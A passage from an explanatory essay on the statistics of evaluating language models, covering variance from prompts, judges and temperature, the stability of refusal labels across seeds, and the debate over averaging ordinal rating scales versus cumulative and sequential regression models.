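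Even some of the minor variations change the request. One that asks for ideas that "go beyond typical uses" averaged 3.63, and one that asks for surprising ideas averaged 3.59. The baseline, a version with a formatting rule and a version full of typing errors all averaged between 3.48 and 3.51. On this task, the averages barely changed when the new wording left the request unchanged. The study used only one task, so other tasks could be more sensitive to wording.

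The small share for repeated samples also depends on the measure. Responses contained about 48 ideas on average, so much of the randomness had averaged out before the analysis. The number of ideas is not averaged this way, and its sampling share was three times as large.

Instructions for judges raise the same problem of definition. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) warns that minor wording changes can move a judge's alignment score by 1 to 5 percentage points, and gives the example of removing an instruction to "default to 1.0". That edit changes the scoring rule, so its effect shouldn't count as prompt variance.

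### Estimating prompt variance from a few prompts

A variance estimated from three prompts rests on three numbers, however many answers lie behind each one. Suppose that an evaluator knows the average effect of each prompt exactly, that these effects follow a normal distribution, and that the estimated variance is 0.05. The 95% interval for the true variance is then:

| Number of prompts | 95% interval for the prompt variance |
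|---|---|
| 3 | 0.014 to 1.97 |
| 6 | 0.019 to 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.024 to 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.029 to 0.11 |

Three prompts are too few to estimate the standard error of a single-prompt evaluation precisely. In the running example, it could be anywhere from 0.17 to 1.41 points, and the upper limit is implausibly large for a scale from 1 to 5.

Published estimates of the variance between prompts are also imprecise. Kishore estimated a variance of 0.053 from four prompts, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons using three types of prompt, then analysed the squared gap between each rating and the pupils' learning gains. The type of prompt accounted for a median of 2% of the variance in this error, with a 95% credible interval from 0 to 58%. Hardy and Kim describe the choice of prompt as a weak lever.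 The interval for its main effect is too wide to support that on its own, although their estimates for several interactions involving prompts are more precise.

Haase and colleagues report that prompts explain 35.8% to 37.1% of the variance in originality. They obtained this interval by resampling answers within each combination of model and prompt, which keeps the ten prompts fixed. The interval therefore describes only those ten prompts and would be far too narrow for a claim about prompts in general.

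Extra wordings are easy to add, so Kishore suggests using six to ten checked paraphrases. An evaluator with only two or three can report the result for each and limit the conclusion to those prompts.

### Judges

A judge's severity affects a mean score in the same way as a prompt's main effect. It increases the variance of the mean score by the variance of severity divided by the number of judges, and using more items does not reduce this term.

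Judges can differ greatly in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese exam essays three times each on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, and differences in severity made up 16.7% of the total variance. Yet across the full study, which also included 1,400 English essays, every judge's correlation with human scores was between .47 and .56. Adding a constant to a judge's scores doesn't change this correlation, so it can't be used to identify a harsh judge. Sunkavalli found that having people score 30 to 100 of the same essays was enough to correct most of the error that calibration can remove.

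Judges and prompts also interact. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring instructions, the ranking of judges from harsh to lenient changed little in Portuguese (rank correlation .89) but more in English (.56). A severity correction estimated under one wording may therefore fail under another.

If the same judge scores two models, its general severity cancels from the difference between them. Its particular liking for one model's style does not. *Ask Which, Not How Good* measured this interaction using 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). With a single judge and unlimited items, the generalizability coefficient for telling systems apart can't exceed

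σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

where σ_s² is the variance between systems and σ_sj² is the variance of the interaction between systems and judges. On questions from the benchmark MT-Bench, this ceiling was .600 for a population represented by all nine judges in the study. It rose to .798 when the analysis left out a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the evaluator says which judges it covers.

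With one judge drawn from the full panel and 30 items, the smallest detectable difference between two systems was 0.63 points on the 0 to 5 scale. With 80 items, it was still 0.54. The 17 MT-Bench improvements that the study collected from published papers were all smaller than that, with a median of 0.17. This comparison is somewhat unfair to those papers, because the study used its own generic scoring instructions. On matched questions, using MT-Bench's own instructions, scale and reference answers reduced the number of judges needed for a coefficient of .8 from 18 to 3.

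Asking judges which of two responses was better raised the ceiling to .986, nearly eliminating it. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so an evaluator has to run both orders.

Rerunning one judge misses much of the variation that comes from changing judges. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), 12 of 15 expected results between pairs of models held in every rerun of the main judge, but only 8 held for every judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the choice of judge was most often the dominant source of variance, while temperature and further repeats mattered much less.

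### Temperature is a setting

Temperature differs from prompts and judges because evaluators usually don't need to generalize to a population of temperatures. Someone chooses the temperature of a deployed system, so the evaluation should use that temperature or report results for several temperatures separately. An average over temperatures 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 describes a mixture that no user encounters. A regression should therefore treat temperature as a fixed effect rather than a random effect.

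When a model gives its score as a single token, the effect of temperature follows from a formula. If p_k is the probability of score k at temperature 1, the probability at temperature T is

p_k(T) = p_k^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all possible scores. Suppose the probabilities of scores 1, 2 and 3 are .6, .3 and .1. At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the squares are .36, .09 and .01. Dividing by their sum, .46, gives about .78, .20 and .02.

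| Temperature | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | .78 | .20 | .02 | 1.24 | 0.47 |
| 1 | .60 | .30 | .10 | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | .47 | .33 | .19 | 1.72 | 0.77 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the spread but also lowers the mean from 1.50 to 1.24. Scores collected at different temperatures therefore measure different quantities, rather than the same quantity with more or less noise.

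Temperature doesn't always shift the mean much. With probabilities of .2, .6 and .2, the mean stays at 2 at every temperature, and over many items upward and downward shifts may cancel. Noisier scores can also rank the items about as accurately. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation for a response rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, but the rank correlation between the average scores and the intended levels stayed near .88.

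Individual scores can vary even when their average is stable. *AgentJudgeBench* found that one judge's alignment score changed by at most 0.6 percentage points between temperatures 0.3 and 1, and treats this as an upper limit on variation between runs. But the alignment score is an average over 3,771 records, so many verdicts could change in opposite directions without moving it.

### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

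Larsen measured the stability of individual labels directly by running each of 876 harmful requests twenty times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The requests are not rewordings of one another, so the results do not measure prompt variance. The table shows the percentage of requests whose five replies at a given temperature did not all get the same label (refusal, partial answer or compliance).

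| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

The average share of requests with more than one label rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Across all twenty runs, the share was 24.9%, but part of that increase is automatic, because a label has more chances to change in twenty runs than in five. Such percentages are comparable only between studies with the same number of runs.

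The share of replies that complied also changed with temperature, with a low of 3.0% at temperature 1. Larsen suspects that the more random replies were less coherent and so less useful, which would not make the models meaningfully safer.

Labels still changed at temperature 0, where the model should always choose its most probable token. Small numerical differences in how the hardware processes batches of requests probably explain much of this. Llama gave five identical replies to 73% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18%. The judge also added noise. It ran at its default temperature of 1 and gave mixed labels on 9 of the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5's replies were identical.

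*Pinned and Still Unstable* reports similar behaviour for judges at temperature 0. Depending on the judge, between 0.13% and about 10% of verdicts varied between identical runs. Stored responses can hide this variation. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the judges looked perfectly consistent until the researchers noticed that 99.8% of the repeated calls had returned a stored copy of an earlier response.

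### What temperature 0 hides

In the earlier example, a model always gives a score of 1 at temperature 0 but would give a higher score 40% of the time at temperature 1. Setting the temperature to 0 discards information about this variation and can also make the result depend more on the prompt's wording.

A judge might choose response A over response B with probability .6 under one prompt and .4 under another, equally good prompt. If a choice of A counts as 1 and B as 0, the variance within each prompt is .24 and the variance between the prompts is .01. At temperature 0, the judge always chooses A under the first prompt and B under the second. The variance within prompts is then zero and the variance between them is .25. The total hasn't changed, but an evaluator who repeats only one of the prompts will find perfect agreement.

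*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* found this pattern in a real judge, Qwen3.6-27B, using 40 items and 48 prompts. As temperature fell from 1 to 0, the probability that two calls with the same prompt disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%. The measure of variation between prompts, corrected for chance differences, rose from .011 to .054. Without this correction, the measure was the same at both temperatures because the fall in noise offset the rise in prompt dependence.

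### Answers given after reasoning

The temperature formula doesn't carry over simply to a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a score. The probability of the score is then a sum over every piece of reasoning that the model might write:

P(score k) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(score k | reasoning)

Temperature affects each token of the reasoning as well as the final score, so it changes which arguments the model is likely to produce. Applying the formula to the overall score probabilities can even predict a change in the wrong direction.

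Suppose that the first token commits the model to one of three lines of reasoning. One has probability .4 and always leads to a score of 3. The other two have probability .3 each and always lead to a score of 1. At temperature 1, the model gives a 1 with probability .6 and its mean score is 1.8. Temperature acts on the probabilities of the three lines of reasoning, which become .47, .26 and .26 at temperature 0.5, so the mean rises to 1.94. At temperature 0, the model always follows the most probable line and gives a 3. The formula instead predicts a mean of 1.62 at temperature 0.5 and 1 at temperature 0.

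Reasoning can also increase the variation between runs. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* compared Gemma 4 31B with and without reasoning on 32 items. With the basic instructions, the probability that two calls with the same prompt disagreed rose from 1.3% to 9.3% when the judge reasoned first, although its verdicts tended to be closer to the correct answers.

When a model reasons before it answers, the final token's probabilities show only the uncertainty that remains after one particular piece of reasoning. To estimate the full response distribution, the evaluator has to generate new reasoning for each sample at the temperature of interest.

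## Treating category numbers as distances

The averages and variance components described so far treat the step from 1 to 2 on a rating scale as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Researchers have debated this practice since Stevens published his classification of scales in 1946. Critics argue that it can put two groups in the wrong order, though much of the dispute is about what the right order is. Defenders say the practice rarely changes a conclusion.

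### The argument against averaging

Larroulet Philippi's *Against Prohibition* sets out the strongest version of the argument, which has two premises. One is Stevens's view that an ordinal scale conveys only order, so any numbering that keeps the order is equally valid. The other is that a conclusion follows from the data only if it holds under every such numbering. Otherwise two analysts could draw opposite conclusions from the same data by choosing different numbers.

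This can happen with models A and B from the running example. Their mean harm scores are 1.90 and 1.96, so B looks slightly more harmful. Labeling the top category 6 instead of 5 keeps the categories in the same order but raises A's mean to 2.05 and B's only to 1.97.

The premise that the scale conveys only order is open to the objection that evaluators usually know more than that. To compare two means, they don't need to know that all the steps are equal. Let g₁ to g₄ be the sizes of the four steps between neighbouring categories. A mean is the value of the lowest category plus each step multiplied by the probability of scoring above it, so

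mean of A − mean of B = −.40g₁ + .05g₂ + .15g₃ + .14g₄

If the last three steps are equal, A has the higher mean whenever the first step is less than 85% as large as each of the others. Since the first step adds only abstract ideas, an evaluator could reasonably judge it much smaller and conclude that A is more harmful on average.

The premise about every numbering allows only conclusions that are certain. Larroulet Philippi argues that data can also make a conclusion more probable. Let H be the hypothesis that A is more harmful on average, and K the condition on the steps that would make it true given the observed scores. If the evaluator's initial beliefs about H and K are independent, and we ignore sampling error, then

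P(H | data) = P(H)P(K) / [P(H)P(K) + (1 − P(H))(1 − P(K))]

An evaluator who starts with P(H) = .5 and P(K) = .8 ends with a probability of .8 for H. The data support H whenever K is more likely than not.

Larroulet Philippi shows that nobody can consistently set P(K) to .5 on the grounds that an ordinal scale gives no reason to choose another value. Suppose that a model C is identical to A, except that all its worst answers get a 4 instead of a 5. The condition for C to be more harmful than B is stricter than the condition for A to be, so the two conditions can't both have a probability of .5.

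Some comparisons of means are valid even under the strict argument. If all the coefficients in the formula for the difference had the same sign, the means would have the same order under every numbering that keeps the categories in order. This happens when one distribution has at least as much probability as the other above every cut of the scale, a relationship called stochastic dominance.

### False alarms, missed effects and distorted sizes

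Liddell and Kruschke (2018) make a more practical case against averaging in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*. They surveyed articles in three psychology journals and found that every article that analysed ordinal data treated the category numbers as measurements. The lecture slides *Ordinal Models* give the number of articles as 68.

Liddell and Kruschke instead recommend a model in which answers follow a normal curve on a latent scale. Thresholds on the scale separate neighboring categories, and the probability of each category is the area under the curve between its thresholds. A figure in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* shows that the mean score then depends on both the mean and the spread of the latent values.

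The table below shows three of the resulting errors for a five-point scale with thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. In every row, group 1 has a latent mean of 4.4 and a standard deviation (SD) of 0.5, which gives a mean score of 4.38. Group 2 always has an SD of 2.5.

| Error | Latent mean, group 1 | Latent mean, group 2 | Mean score, group 1 | Mean score, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.38 | 3.78 |
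| Missed effect | 4.4 | 5.8 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| Reversed order | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.38 | 3.97 |

Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) summarise these findings in a tutorial on ordinal regression and list distorted effect sizes among the errors. Distortion can occur even when the groups have equal spread. With a latent standard deviation of 1 and the same thresholds, latent means of 3, 4, 5 and 6 give mean scores of 3.00, 3.93, 4.62 and 4.93. If an instruction improves two language models by one latent point each, the mean score rises by 0.93 for a model that starts at 3 but by only 0.31 for a model that starts at 5. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that the instruction works better on the weaker model. Liddell and Kruschke also demonstrate such false interactions.

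### How a reversal happens

In the last row of the table, group 2 has the higher latent mean but the lower mean score. The category probabilities are:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (latent mean 4.4, SD 0.5) | .00 | .00 | .04 | .54 | .42 | 4.38 |
| Group 2 (latent mean 4.8, SD 2.5) | .09 | .09 | .12 | .15 | .55 | 3.97 |

The main cause is the ceiling of the scale. About 55% of group 2's answers lie above the top threshold. They average 6.6 on the latent scale, but each counts as only 5, which lowers the group's mean by 0.88. Another 9% lie below the lowest threshold. They average 0.3, but each counts as 1, which raises the mean by only 0.06. Together, these effects lower the mean from 4.8 to 3.98, and rounding within the middle categories accounts for the remaining 0.01. The ceiling barely lowers group 1's mean, because its answers in the top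 category average 4.9 on the latent scale and count as 5.

The reversal in this example requires the two groups to have unequal spread. If they had the same standard deviation and the same thresholds, the group with the higher latent mean would be more likely to score above each threshold, so its mean score would be higher. Unequal steps between thresholds can't be the cause, because the thresholds here are equally spaced. The reversal also depends on where the latent means fall on the scale. With a latent mean of 3, the losses at the top and the gains at the bottom would cancel, and the mean score would be 3 whatever the spread.

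Collecting more data does not help. With 100 independent answers per group, the difference of 0.41 points is already 2.8 standard errors, and a larger sample would only make the evaluator more confident in the order of the mean scores.

Liddell and Kruschke report that averaging several ordinal items doesn't reduce these problems. If ten items all have the thresholds and latent distributions of this example, each has an expected difference of 0.41 points in the same direction, and so does their average. Items with higher thresholds could reduce the error, because they would distinguish between answers that now all get a 5. But that improvement would come from better items rather than from averaging.

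Reversals also occur in real data. *Ordinal Models* compares the ratings of two films on IMDB. A t test, which compares means, put one film 0.14 standard deviations above the other (95% interval 0.04 to 0.23). An ordinal model that allowed the films to have different spreads put it 0.20 below (0.09 to 0.31). According to the slides, this example is cherry-picked and nobody knows how often such errors occur.

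A blog post by Kruschke, *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018), analyses ratings of 30 films using two models with the same hierarchical structure. One treats the stars as measurements and the other as ordered categories. The ordinal model fitted the ratings much better and ranked the films quite differently. The better fit is good evidence that a normal curve describes star ratings badly, but it doesn't settle whether viewers should care about a film's latent mean.

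### In defence of the average

In *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics*, Norman (2010) defends using ordinary statistical tests on Likert data, which are ratings on an ordered scale such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Norman argues that these tests are robust, meaning that they work well even when the data violate their assumptions.

Norman cites a 1960 study by Boneau that used samples of 5 and 15 from normal, rectangular and exponential distributions. The tests should have produced false positives 5% of the time, and 17 of the 20 calculated rates were between 4% and 7%. Norman also compared Pearson correlations, which use the numbers themselves, with Spearman correlations, which use only ranks. Across a set of ratings, the two coefficients had a correlation of .99 with each other, and severe skew reduced this only to .987.

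This is good evidence that a t test gives roughly the right rate of false positives for a difference between mean scores. But Liddell and Kruschke's objection is about drawing conclusions about latent means from mean scores. In the reversal, group 1 does have the higher mean score, so a t test that finds this is correct. The mistake would be to conclude that group 1 also has the higher latent mean. Norman accepts that, strictly speaking, the numbers don't support conclusions about a latent characteristic.

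*Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) draws the same distinction, noting that the assumptions behind statistical tests rarely concern the type of scale.

But Norman goes further and argues that studies of non-normal data essentially settle the question for ordinal data too. The reversal is a counterexample, since its latent values are normal and its thresholds are evenly spaced. Unequal spread makes the reversal possible. Norman's summary also describes the tests as safe with unequal variances, but the Boneau results it relies on concern sample size and the shape of the distribution.

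Norman also reports the view that single ratings may be ordinal but sums of many ratings form an interval scale. A sum has more possible values than a single rating, but adding scores can't recover differences above the top threshold that none of the items recorded.

A stronger defence is that the mean score is sometimes what the evaluator wants to know. If a judge gives one point for each of five required facts, the mean is the average number of facts, and the evaluator needs no latent scale. An evaluator can also choose values for the categories deliberately. Suppose harm scores of 1 to 5 carry penalties of 0, 0, 1, 5 and 20. The expected penalty per answer is then 3.30 for model A and 0.55 for model B. People may disagree about the penalties, but their average has a clear meaning. Averaging the default numbers 1 to 5 also implies a set of penalties, although usually nobody has chosen them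 deliberately.

### The latent order is also an assumption

In the reversal, Group 2 has the higher mean only on an assumed latent scale. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) points out that if an analyst stretches or compresses this scale in any way that keeps its order, and moves the thresholds along with it, the model fits the data equally well.

Suppose we replace every latent value x in the example with −e^(−x). This keeps the order and all the category probabilities but compresses the top of the scale and stretches the bottom. Group 1 now has the higher latent mean, −0.01 compared with −0.19. We can't tell from the data which version of the scale is right.

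The economists Bond and Lang made this point about happiness surveys. As *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) explains, they showed that researchers can't rank groups by mean happiness without treating the answers as measurements or assuming a shape for the latent distribution. The problem always arises when two normal latent distributions have different spreads, because their cumulative curves then cross and some rescaling will reverse the order of the means.

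*Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) suggests interpreting the estimates as medians instead. The estimates stay the same because the mean and median of a normal distribution are equal. An increasing transformation can't change the order of two medians, so group 2 has the higher latent median under every rescaling. In this example, the raw scores alone show this, because the median is 5 in group 2 and 4 in group 1.

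Other reasonable summaries favour group 1. If an evaluator draws one answer from each group at random, group 1's answer has the higher score 36% of the time, group 2's does 32% of the time, and the rest are ties. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test is based on this comparison, which uses only the order of the scores. So summaries can disagree even when none of them uses means, because group 2 has both more top scores and more very low ones, and each summary weighs these differently.

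### Stochastic dominance

Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) argue in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* that researchers should check for stochastic dominance before comparing means, medians or ranks. If neither distribution dominates, a single summary gives an order that doesn't hold across the whole scale.

They illustrate this with invented data on how often Marines and college students feel sad, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The table gives the share of answers at or below each category in two scenarios, followed by the shares for models A and B.

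| | ≤ 1 | ≤ 2 | ≤ 3 | ≤ 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines, scenario I | .30 | .55 | .75 | .90 | 2.50 |
| Students, scenario I | .20 | .40 | .60 | .80 | 3.00 |
| Marines, scenario II | .40 | .55 | .60 | .70 | 2.75 |
| Students, scenario II | .05 | .17 | .36 | .80 | 3.62 |
| Model A | .70 | .75 | .80 | .85 | 1.90 |
| Model B | .30 | .80 | .95 | .99 | 1.96 |

Students have the higher mean in both scenarios. In scenario I, a larger share of students than Marines is also above every cut between categories, so the students' distribution dominates. In scenario II, 40% of Marines are never sad and 30% are always sad, compared with 5% and 20% of students. The two groups' cumulative shares cross between categories 3 and 4, while those of models A and B cross between categories 1 and 2.

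Sample proportions can cross by chance, so Schnuerch and colleagues test for dominance with four models. They give both groups the same normal latent distribution but let each group have its own thresholds. With no further restrictions, this setup can reproduce any pair of response distributions. The models differ in what they allow for the gaps between the two groups' corresponding thresholds:

- The null model sets every gap to zero, so the distributions are identical.
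- The shift model makes every gap the same size. This is equivalent to moving the mean in an ordinary ordinal regression.
- The dominance model lets the gaps differ in size but not in direction.
- The unconstrained model allows gaps in both directions, so the distributions can cross.

Each model is a special case of the one after it. Only the shift model depends on choosing a normal curve, because gaps that are equal on one latent scale may be unequal on another. The researchers compare the models with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicted the data than another.

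Schnuerch and colleagues applied the method to a survey in which more than 11,000 Americans rated how President Trump and their state officials were responding to the Covid-19 pandemic. Trump received more "excellent" ratings than state officials (24% compared with 21%) and far more "poor" ratings (32% compared with 8%). The data favoured the unconstrained model by hundreds of orders of magnitude. The researchers conclude that it makes little sense to ask whether the public rated Trump better or worse than state officials. When they analysed Republicans and Democrats separately, the data favoured the dominance model over the unconstrained model by about 7 to 1 in each party, with Trump ahead among Republicans and behind among Democrats. These ratios are modest for such large samples because the method limits how strongly the data can favour dominance.

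The researchers' conclusion about the public as a whole seems too strict. State officials have the higher mean unless the step from "good" to "excellent" is about 15 times as large as each of the other steps, by the same calculation as for models A and B. Few people would believe that, so the order of the means is reliable even without dominance, but the order of A and B depends on whether one step is slightly smaller than the others. Still, a mean would have hidden how strongly Trump divided the public, and the failure of dominance led the researchers to the explanation.

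The method compares two independent sets of answers to a single question. A language model's repeated answers to the same items are not independent, so an evaluator would have to extend the method before using it on them.

### The debate in 2026

Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, argue for using ordinal regression in human-computer interaction research. They reviewed 94 papers from CHI 2024, the field's main conference. Of 527 tests on ordinal data, 319 assumed that the categories were measurements.

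Almost half of those 319 tests were nonparametric, and many researchers consider such tests suitable for ordinal data. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is nonparametric, but it subtracts paired scores before ranking the differences, so it treats a change from 1 to 3 as larger than a change from 4 to 5. Only ten analyses in the sample used a cumulative model, the type of ordinal regression that Syiem and Velloso recommend.

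According to Syiem and Velloso, researchers largely agree that such tests are unsuitable for a single rating item but still disagree about averages of several items. They don't take a side on the averages, and they think metric assumptions are unlikely to cause problems in themselves if authors openly state them and their drawbacks.

They also reanalysed a study of 102 people who learned to assemble a puzzle in virtual reality under four conditions. The original analysis found no significant differences in how useful people found the training or in any of nine workload ratings. Using an ordinal model, they also found no significant differences in usefulness, but people who watched an avatar of themselves reported less physical demand (0.68 latent standard deviations, p = .019) and more stress (0.60, p = .037) than people who did the task.

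These two results are weak evidence that the choice of model matters. The reanalysis made 27 comparisons (three conditions against a reference condition on each of nine ratings), which would produce one or two significant results by chance. The original tests compared all four conditions at once, so part of the disagreement may come from testing different hypotheses. For physical demand, Syiem and Velloso describe the difference between the two models' confidence intervals as minor.

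For simplicity, the reanalysis gave every condition the same latent spread, as the shift model does. An ordinal model must at least let the spread differ between groups to represent crossing distributions like those in the reversal.

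## Models for ordered and unordered categories

Liddell and Kruschke's alternative to averaging, which divides a normal curve with thresholds, is a cumulative model. Cumulative models are the most widely applicable regression models for ordered categories. In their basic form, they assume that two groups differ by a single shift, which is not how models A and B differ.

### From a latent value to category probabilities

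A cumulative model gives each answer an unobserved value y*, made up of a position η and a random deviation ε:

y* = η + ε

The position depends on whatever the analyst includes in the regression, such as which language model wrote the answer. On a five-point scale, four thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ < τ₃ < τ₄ divide the latent scale, and an answer gets a score of k if y* lies between τ_(k−1) and τ_k. If F(x) is the probability that ε is at most x, then

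P(score ≤ k) = F(τ_k − η)

P(score = k) = F(τ_k − η) − F(τ_(k−1) − η)

For the lowest category the second term is 0, and for the highest category the first term is 1.

The analyst also chooses the shape of F, which is the normal distribution in a probit model and the logistic distribution, F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), in a logit model. In the logit model, the log-odds of scoring k or lower are τ_k − η. Probit and logit are called link functions because they convert probabilities into positions on the latent scale. Logit coefficients are usually 1.6 to 1.8 times as large as probit coefficients, but the predicted probabilities tend to be similar.

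Model B's answers score at or below 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities .30, .80, .95 and .99. In a probit model with B at position 0, the thresholds are the standard normal quantiles for those probabilities, which are −0.52, 0.84, 1.64 and 2.33. The gaps between them are unequal, at 1.37, 0.80 and 0.68. If a new system prompt moved B up by 0.5, that single shift would change all five category probabilities, from .30, .50, .15, .04 and .01 to .153, .481, .240, .092 and .034. The probability of a 4 or 5 would rise from .05 to .126.

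*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) uses a logit version with a random effect for each participant to compare answers from three language models with those of human therapists. The outcome is the difference between a participant's ratings of the two answers, from −4 to 4, so the model has nine categories and eight thresholds. But subtracting the ratings reintroduces the assumption that the steps between them are equal, as it does in the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

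### What the analyst has to fix

The data don't determine where zero lies on the latent scale or how large its units are. Adding 10 to every position and threshold leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every position, threshold and standard deviation. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) makes the same point about a cumulative model of judges' scores.

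The analyst therefore has to fix two quantities. Analysts usually set one group's position to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, then estimate all the thresholds. They can instead fix two thresholds, for example at 1.5 and 4.5, and estimate every group's position and spread. Both choices give the same predictions, but a latent difference of 0.4 has a different meaning in each, so a report should state which quantities were fixed.

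### One shift for every cut

In the basic logit model, the log-odds of scoring k or lower differ between two groups by the same amount at every cut, because τ_k cancels in the subtraction. The ratio of the two groups' odds is therefore constant, which gives the assumption its name, proportional odds. The analyst can check it by calculating the log-odds at each cut:

| Log-odds of scoring at or below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
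|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.85 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.73 |
| Model B | −0.85 | 1.39 | 2.94 | 4.60 |
| A minus B, before rounding | 1.69 | −0.29 | −1.56 | −2.86 |

No single shift can describe differences that run from 1.69 to −2.86. If an analyst fits one anyway to equal numbers of answers from each model, the estimate puts B 0.97 above A, largely because B so often scores above 1. The fitted ordinal model then puts A and B in the wrong order on the outcome that matters most, a score of 4 or 5. It predicts that outcome for 7% of A's answers and 16% of B's, but the true figures are 20% and 5%.

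Violations of proportional odds are often milder. The 2006 US General Social Survey asked whether the government should fund stem-cell research, with four answers from "definitely not" to "definitely". The log-odds of a more favourable answer were higher for people with liberal religious beliefs than for those with moderate beliefs at all three cuts between answers, by 0.16, 0.33 and 0.73. The first and last differences have standard errors of about 0.30 and 0.18, so some of the variation could be chance. A single shift for all three cuts would get the direction right but understate the difference at the top of the scale.

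### A separate spread for each group

A simple remedy is to give each group its own latent standard deviation σ:

P(score ≤ k) = F((τ_k − η)/σ)

This adds one parameter per extra group. The next table compares the results for A and B:

| | A: 4 or 5 | A: 5 | B: 4 or 5 | B: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | .20 | .15 | .05 | .01 |
| One shift (logit) | .07 | .04 | .16 | .11 |
| Separate spreads (probit) | .19 | .15 | .05 | .01 |

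The second model fits well, but its parameters are easy to misread. With B's position fixed at 0 and its spread at 1, A has a position of −3.7 and a spread of 6.1. Someone who compared only the positions would conclude that A is much safer, but A is four times as likely to get a 4 or 5.

In many data sets, the spreads barely differ between groups. *Ordinal Models* analyses mood ratings from 1 to 6 given by 1,160 festivalgoers, comparing people who had taken hallucinogens in the past 24 hours with those who had not. The estimated spread among users was 0.92 times that of the other group, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 1.08.

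Judges can also distort the spread of scores. *CORDIAL* (2026) treats a language model's ordinal output as a reading from a noisy sensor with systematic errors in offset, gain and concentration. It corrects these errors with a five-parameter Bayesian model and a small number of labels.

### A separate effect at each cut

The analyst can also estimate category-specific effects, meaning a separate effect for each cut. With only two groups and no other predictors, a cumulative model with these effects reproduces the observed shares.

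A cumulative model with category-specific effects can produce impossible results when a predictor is numerical, such as temperature. Suppose the log-odds of scoring 1 are 2T − 1 at temperature T, and the log-odds of scoring 1 or 2 are 0.5T + 0.5. Above T = 1, the first exceeds the second, so scoring 1 is more probable than scoring 1 or 2, and the probability of scoring 2 is negative. Sequential and adjacent-category models can have category-specific effects without this problem.

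A sequential model treats the score as the result of a series of steps. At each step the answer either stops at the current category or continues to a higher one:

P(score = k | score ≥ k) = F(τ_k − η_k)

The thresholds don't have to be in order, because each belongs to a different step. For A and B, the probabilities of continuing are:

| Step | Model A | Model B | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
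| Beyond 1 | .30 | .70 | −1.69 |
| Beyond 2, if at least 2 | .83 | .29 | 2.53 |
| Beyond 3, if at least 3 | .80 | .25 | 2.48 |
| Beyond 4, if at least 4 | .75 | .20 | 2.48 |

A is less likely than B to score above 1, but when it does, it usually reaches the highest score. One effect for the first step and another for the remaining three would describe the difference almost perfectly. The last three values are this close to each other only because the probabilities are invented. But many real replies to harmful requests plausibly involve a decision about whether to refuse, then one about how much to help, and a sequential model can estimate separate effects for each.

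An adjacent-category model compares each category only with its neighbour. With a logit link, it models the log of P(score = k + 1)/P(score = k). This model is harder to connect with a process that could have produced the scores, and people often choose it for mathematical convenience, especially in educational testing. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula of this type for judges' scores, with terms for the model's ability, the item's difficulty and the judge's severity. The paper describes the thresholds as being on the cumulative logit scale, but in the formula they determine the log-odds between neighbouring categories.

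Estimating separate effects requires data in every category. None of the 184 hallucinogen users in *Ordinal Models* chose either of the two lowest moods, so their answers put no upper limit on the effect at the bottom of the scale. The slides add a prior, a distribution of effects considered plausible before seeing the data, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The estimate for the lowest pair of categories is then 0.38, with an interval from −2.00 to 3.02, which mostly reflects the prior. The slides also compare how well four models would predict answers left out of the fitting. The model with category-specific effects did slightly worse than the simpler ones. It scored 2.9 units of log probability below the best model, with a standard error of 2.1. The highest harm scores are often just as rare, so an analyst may have to use one effect for several steps.

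### Categories without an order

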